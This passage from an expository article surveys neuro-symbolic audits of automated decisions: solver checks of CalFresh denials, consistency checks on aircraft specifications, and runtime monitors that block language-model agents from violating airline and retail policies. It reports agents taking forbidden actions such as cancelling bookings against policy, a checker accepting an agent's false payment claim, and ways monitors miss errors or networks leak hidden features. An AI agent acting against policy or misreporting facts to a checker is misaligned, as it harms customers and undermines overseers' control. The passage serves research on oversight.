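A "satisfiable" result shows only that the statements are consistent. Entailment is stronger, because it requires the outcome to be true whenever the law and the facts are. To test for it, the auditor gives the solver the law, the facts and the opposite outcome. If the result is "unsatisfiable", the law and the facts entail the original outcome.

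Suppose a woman who also lives alone has a gross income of $1,000 a month and receives the same letter as the man in San Diego. The auditor checks the rule and the facts with each possible outcome:

| Gross income | With "not eligible" | With "eligible" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,678.41 | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The refusal follows |
| $1,000 | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Neither outcome follows |

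The rule applies only to people above the limit, so it doesn't settle her case. Her letter is plainly false, but the solver would accept it using the formulas as printed in the paper. The county's reason is an "if … then" statement, which is automatically true when its "if" part is false. The formula doesn't include the claim that her income is above the limit. If the auditor adds that claim as a separate statement, the solver will find that it contradicts the $1,000.

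Even then, the auditor has shown only that the reason is false. To prove that the woman should have received benefits, the auditor needs a rule that guarantees eligibility, such as "anyone who meets all of these conditions is eligible". None of the three example rules in the paper does this. If every encoded rule were a ground for refusal, no refusal could contradict the rules. A rule that guarantees eligibility is harder to write, because the auditor has to be sure that the list of conditions is complete.

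In soid, the tool for cross-examining programs, "might" questions likewise test for consistency and "would" questions test for entailment.

### Rules that look for errors in a file

The solver in the CalFresh study does not check whether the facts in the file are true, and neither do replays, cryptographic proofs or robustness certificates. Rules can sometimes help check the facts, because facts about the same thing constrain one another.

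*NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to audit declared aircraft specifications rather than the decisions of an AI system. The figures in a specification, such as mass, wingspan, thrust and range, have to be consistent with one another. For example, the aspect ratio of a wing is the wingspan squared divided by the wing area. Other relations are looser, so the software learns from real aircraft how much variation is normal.

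In one test, the researchers lowered the total thrust of a narrow-body jet from 192.2 to 160.17 kilonewtons. The software dealt with the altered record as follows:

1. It measured how badly the record violated each relation. The largest violation was in the ratio of thrust to weight, which was 0.240, while the learned range ran from 0.278 to 0.332.
2. It changed one field at a time to see which change would make the record consistent again. A low ratio could mean that the thrust is too low or the mass too high, but changing the thrust alone was enough to bring the whole record below the alarm threshold.
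3. It proposed a corrected thrust of 204.59 kilonewtons. This was closer to the true value, though still about 6% too high.

On test records with errors, the software ranked a violated relation first 94.2% of the time. An established method for checking statistical records did so 79.5% of the time. The software identified the altered field 59.3% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a method that looks for the fewest fields to change and breaks ties at random.

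The 94.2% and 59.3% come from different tests. In the test that gave 94.2%, a checker based on the same physical relations had confirmed that each error broke one of them, and the software had trained on that checker's labels. On errors of this kind, the software found the altered field 74.2% of the time. The 59.3% comes from errors that the researchers labelled without using any of the relations. Across that whole dataset, about a third of the altered records broke no relation, so no physical check could have caught them.

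All the errors were artificial, and the test set contained only 16 aircraft. The software also reported violations in 7.4% of its checks on clean records and records with harmless noise. At that rate, a correct record that goes through ten checks would get 0.74 false alarms on average. The method is also weak against careful liars. When the researchers let a simulated liar change up to five other fields to hide a false one, 93.6% of the attempts passed.

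Basciano and colleagues say that engineers could adapt the software to other systems by replacing the rules, image checks, artificial errors and data. A loan file would be a difficult case, because few of its facts constrain one another. If an applicant's file contains a default by someone else with the same name, the default might not conflict with the applicant's income, savings or employment.

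### Rules that check an agent's actions

Rules can also stop a bad decision before it takes effect. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety shields" for learned controllers. A shield either replaces an unsafe action with a safe one or removes the unsafe options before the controller chooses.

Agents based on language models need something similar. An airline's agent might cancel a booking against the airline's policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that the software tools in realistic tests often accept any well-formed request. The policy then exists only as text the model is supposed to follow, so when the model fails to apply it, the forbidden action succeeds without warning.

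The airline could ask another language model to approve each action, but this checker can make mistakes too. In a test described in *PolicyGuard* (2026), a checker accepted an agent's claim that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a fare difference of $192. The booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another case, the checker blocked an agent until the agent formally repeated an offer of insurance that the customer had already declined.

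He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use explicit rules instead. One of their airline rules requires an agent to check that no flight in a booking has already taken place before it cancels the booking:

for every cancellation c, there is an earlier check c′ of the same booking, and c′ found that no flights had been flown

A language model drafts the rules from the company's written policy, and people correct them. The agent writes a plan for each task, and a program tries to prove that every way of carrying out the plan obeys the rules. The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor compares each proposed action with the rules and blocks any violation. The agent can then use the plan to find another way to finish the task.

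The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks, which involved airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files and documents. No run broke an encoded rule. The best result for any competing method on any set of tasks was 93% of tasks without a violation. These are the results for the strongest of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | No violation, without checks | No violation, Soteria | Completed with no violation, best alternative | Completed with no violation, Soteria |
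|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82.0% | 100% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 87.7% | 100% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 55.8% | 100% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The 100% follows from the design, because the monitor blocks every action that would break one of the rules used to count violations. When the researchers kept the verified plans but removed the monitor, two other models broke at least one rule in 20% and 42% of airline tasks. The higher completion rates are better evidence that the system is useful, since an agent could avoid violations by doing nothing. But an airline task cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without any checks.

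The result also depends on whether the rules match the policy. He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based check, warns that a program that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be wrong if a rule is incorrect or lacks an exception.

Procedural rules are easier to encode than criteria for good judgment. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses drug manufacturers, which must investigate contaminated materials and other deviations. The paper proposes that a formal model of the process determine which steps an agent may take, so that it can't skip an approval. But when the agent rates the severity of a deviation, the software can only check that the answer is "minor", "major" or "critical", not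 whether it is correct.

An auditor can apply the same rules to a past action if the log contains enough information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the value of such checks depends as much on what the log contains as on what the rule language can express. For example, if a log shows that an agent checked a booking and then cancelled one, but leaves out the booking numbers, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the airline's rule.

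### Decision systems with readable steps

Developers can make a system easier to audit by building readable steps into it. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first converts the input into concepts that people understand, and a second part uses only those concepts to produce the output. A lender could train a network to extract the five features of the lending rule from payslips and bank records, then apply the rule to those features to make the decision.

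If the network misread a document and reported a default for applicant A, the auditor could see D = 1, change it to 0 and run the rule again. The rule would still refuse A, so she would know that the misreading alone had not caused the refusal.

DeepProbLog also handles uncertainty. Renkhoff and colleagues give it as an example of neural networks that supply symbols to a logical system. Suppose an applicant has long employment, no savings and no favoured postcode, and so needs both sufficient income and no recent default to reach the pass mark. The network assigns a 90% probability to sufficient income and a 20% probability to a recent default. If income and default are independent, the probability of approval is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The auditor can see both estimates, and if she confirms that there was no default, the probability of approval rises to 0.9.

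The neural and logical parts can learn together from final decisions, so the developer doesn't have to label every concept by hand. But the network can then learn the wrong meanings. In the lending rule, income and default contribute 3I − 3D points. Suppose the network reports "sufficient income" for everyone without a default, and "recent default" for everyone without sufficient income. The contribution becomes

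3(1 − D) − 3(1 − I) = 3I − 3D

Every applicant still gets the correct score, and the readable steps for A and B also look correct. But the records would show someone with insufficient income and no default as having sufficient income and a default. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Tests of the final decisions can't detect it, so the developer has to compare the concepts with the original documents for at least some applicants.

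A bottleneck can also leak information. If the network passes on a number such as 0.93 for income instead of a yes or no, it could make that number slightly higher for people with a favoured postcode, and the auditor would see only a plausible estimate of income.

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that language models should have several readable checkpoints. "Generative interpretability" requires that people can understand each checkpoint without a separate tool, and that changing its value changes the computation that follows. In Yang's example, a customer-service system has a checkpoint for the refund amount. If the policy allowed at most $100 and the model arrived at $1,000, a person or a rule could correct the amount before the company paid.

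Yang argues that one checkpoint isn't enough, because it can't show which step caused an error. Making the whole model readable would be too restrictive, since neural networks save space by storing many more concepts than they have dimensions. A written chain of thought doesn't qualify either, because it may not reflect the model's computation.

The proposal includes no experiments, and Yang acknowledges serious obstacles. Nobody has built a formal vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge, and most existing neuro-symbolic systems follow a fixed procedure for one task. Readable checkpoints also would not rule out reasoning shortcuts. In the lending example, changing the "default" value changes the score even though the value is mislabelled, so the network would pass a test of whether the auditor can intervene.

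### When the translation is wrong

The strongest objection to neuro-symbolic audits is that the formal statement may not mean the same as the text. Suppose a regulation excludes households whose net income, after deductions, is above $1,100. A household has a gross income of $1,400 and a net income of $900, so this regulation doesn't exclude it. If the language model reads "net" as "gross", it writes

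GrossIncome > 1,100 → ¬Eligible

The solver then proves that the household is ineligible. Every step of the proof is valid, but the law contains no such rule. If the model makes the same mistake when it translates the county's notice, the two formulas will agree and the error will be harder to see. The CalFresh system is exposed to this risk because it uses the same model and instructions for both translations.

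The published CalFresh examples contain problems of this kind. The hearing record shows that the county applied a gross income limit of $1,354 to the man in San Diego. The paper uses $2,082, a higher limit for households with a status called modified categorical eligibility. His income was above both limits, so the outcome was the same. But the choice of limit could decide the case for someone with an income of $1,700, and the encoded limit depends only on household size.

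The rule for students is also wrong as printed. The regulation requires students to have an exemption in order to be eligible. The formula leaves out eligibility and states that every student has an exemption:

Student → Exemption

The solver would report a contradiction even if a county correctly refused a student without an exemption. The formula should be (Student ∧ ¬Exemption) → ¬Eligible. The solver made mistakes only on student status, though the error in the formula may not be the reason.

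*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few measurements of how often such systems go wrong. In its system, a language model extracts facts from a text twice, and a solver derives an answer from each version. The system withholds the answer if the two answers disagree. Another model call then checks the extracted facts against the source. The table shows the results for two models, Seed and DeepSeek, on ContractNLI, a public set of questions about contracts.

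| | Seed | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the system answered | 93.0% | 79.9% |
| Correct, out of those it answered | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 81.4% | 70.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions, with ordinary written reasoning | 79.6% | 79.9% |

More than one in ten answers were wrong even after these checks. The solver follows fixed rules, so most of the errors probably arose when the model translated the text. The error rate depends heavily on the material. On 240 controlled legal questions, translating the text once and then running a solver gave the right answer 98.8% of the time.

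### How auditors can catch translation errors

Repeating the translation helps if the errors are independent. Suppose each translation leads to the wrong answer 10% of the time, and only two answers are possible. Two independent translations will both be wrong 1% of the time and will disagree 18% of the time, and the auditor can look more closely at the cases where they disagree. But if the model mistranslates an ambiguous sentence in the same way every time, both translations will still be wrong in 10% of cases.

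Checking the facts against the source can catch some of these shared errors. For DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers passed the comparison of two translations. The extra check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. The published figures imply that the error rate among the remaining answers fell from about 14% to 11%. For Seed, the check withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones. Li and colleagues warn that the model checking the facts can share the bias of the model that extracted them.

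Withholding an answer is more acceptable in an audit than in a chatbot, because the auditor can pass the case to a person. With DeepSeek, the auditor would need to do this for about one case in five.

An auditor can also have the formula translated back into ordinary language. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes coverage (every relevant requirement has a rule) from faithfulness (every rule has support in the text). To test faithfulness, its system has a model describe the formal rule without seeing the regulation, so the model can't silently correct a mistake. The system then compares the description with the original text. Given the faulty income rule, the model should write "gross income", and the comparison would expose the error. This test wouldn't help if the rule correctly used net income but somebody had entered the household's gross income as the value.

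Some translation errors can be detected without reading the policy. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a shop's policy that told its agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The translated rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the only two tools that could authenticate a customer, so the agent could never have used any of them. A simple program can detect this error by comparing the rule with the list of tools. It can also find rules that refer to information a tool doesn't provide. Depending on the software, such a rule may always block an action or never block it. But the program would accept a rule that works without errors and has the wrong meaning.

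People therefore still have to read the translations. He and colleagues needed a few hours for each of their three sets of tasks, which had between 24 and 41 rules. Their reviewers went through the policy clause by clause to check whether each enforceable requirement had a rule.

An auditor who has found a contradiction in a single case only needs to check the few statements in the unsatisfiable core. If those statements are correct, including their exceptions, the contradiction is real even if other rules contain mistakes. A "satisfiable" result is harder to trust, because one missing or mistranslated rule anywhere in the system could have hidden a conflict.

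Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that welfare law contains many terms that can't be reduced to a formula until someone makes a judgment. Under California's rules, for example, a county may count only income that it can "reasonably anticipate". The man in San Diego testified at his hearing in September 2020 that his unemployment benefits might end that month. If the county had been required to exclude those benefits, his gross income would have been $728.11, well below both limits. The judge upheld the county's decision, but the solver didn't test whether the county could reasonably anticipate the benefits, because it received the $2,678.41 as a fact.
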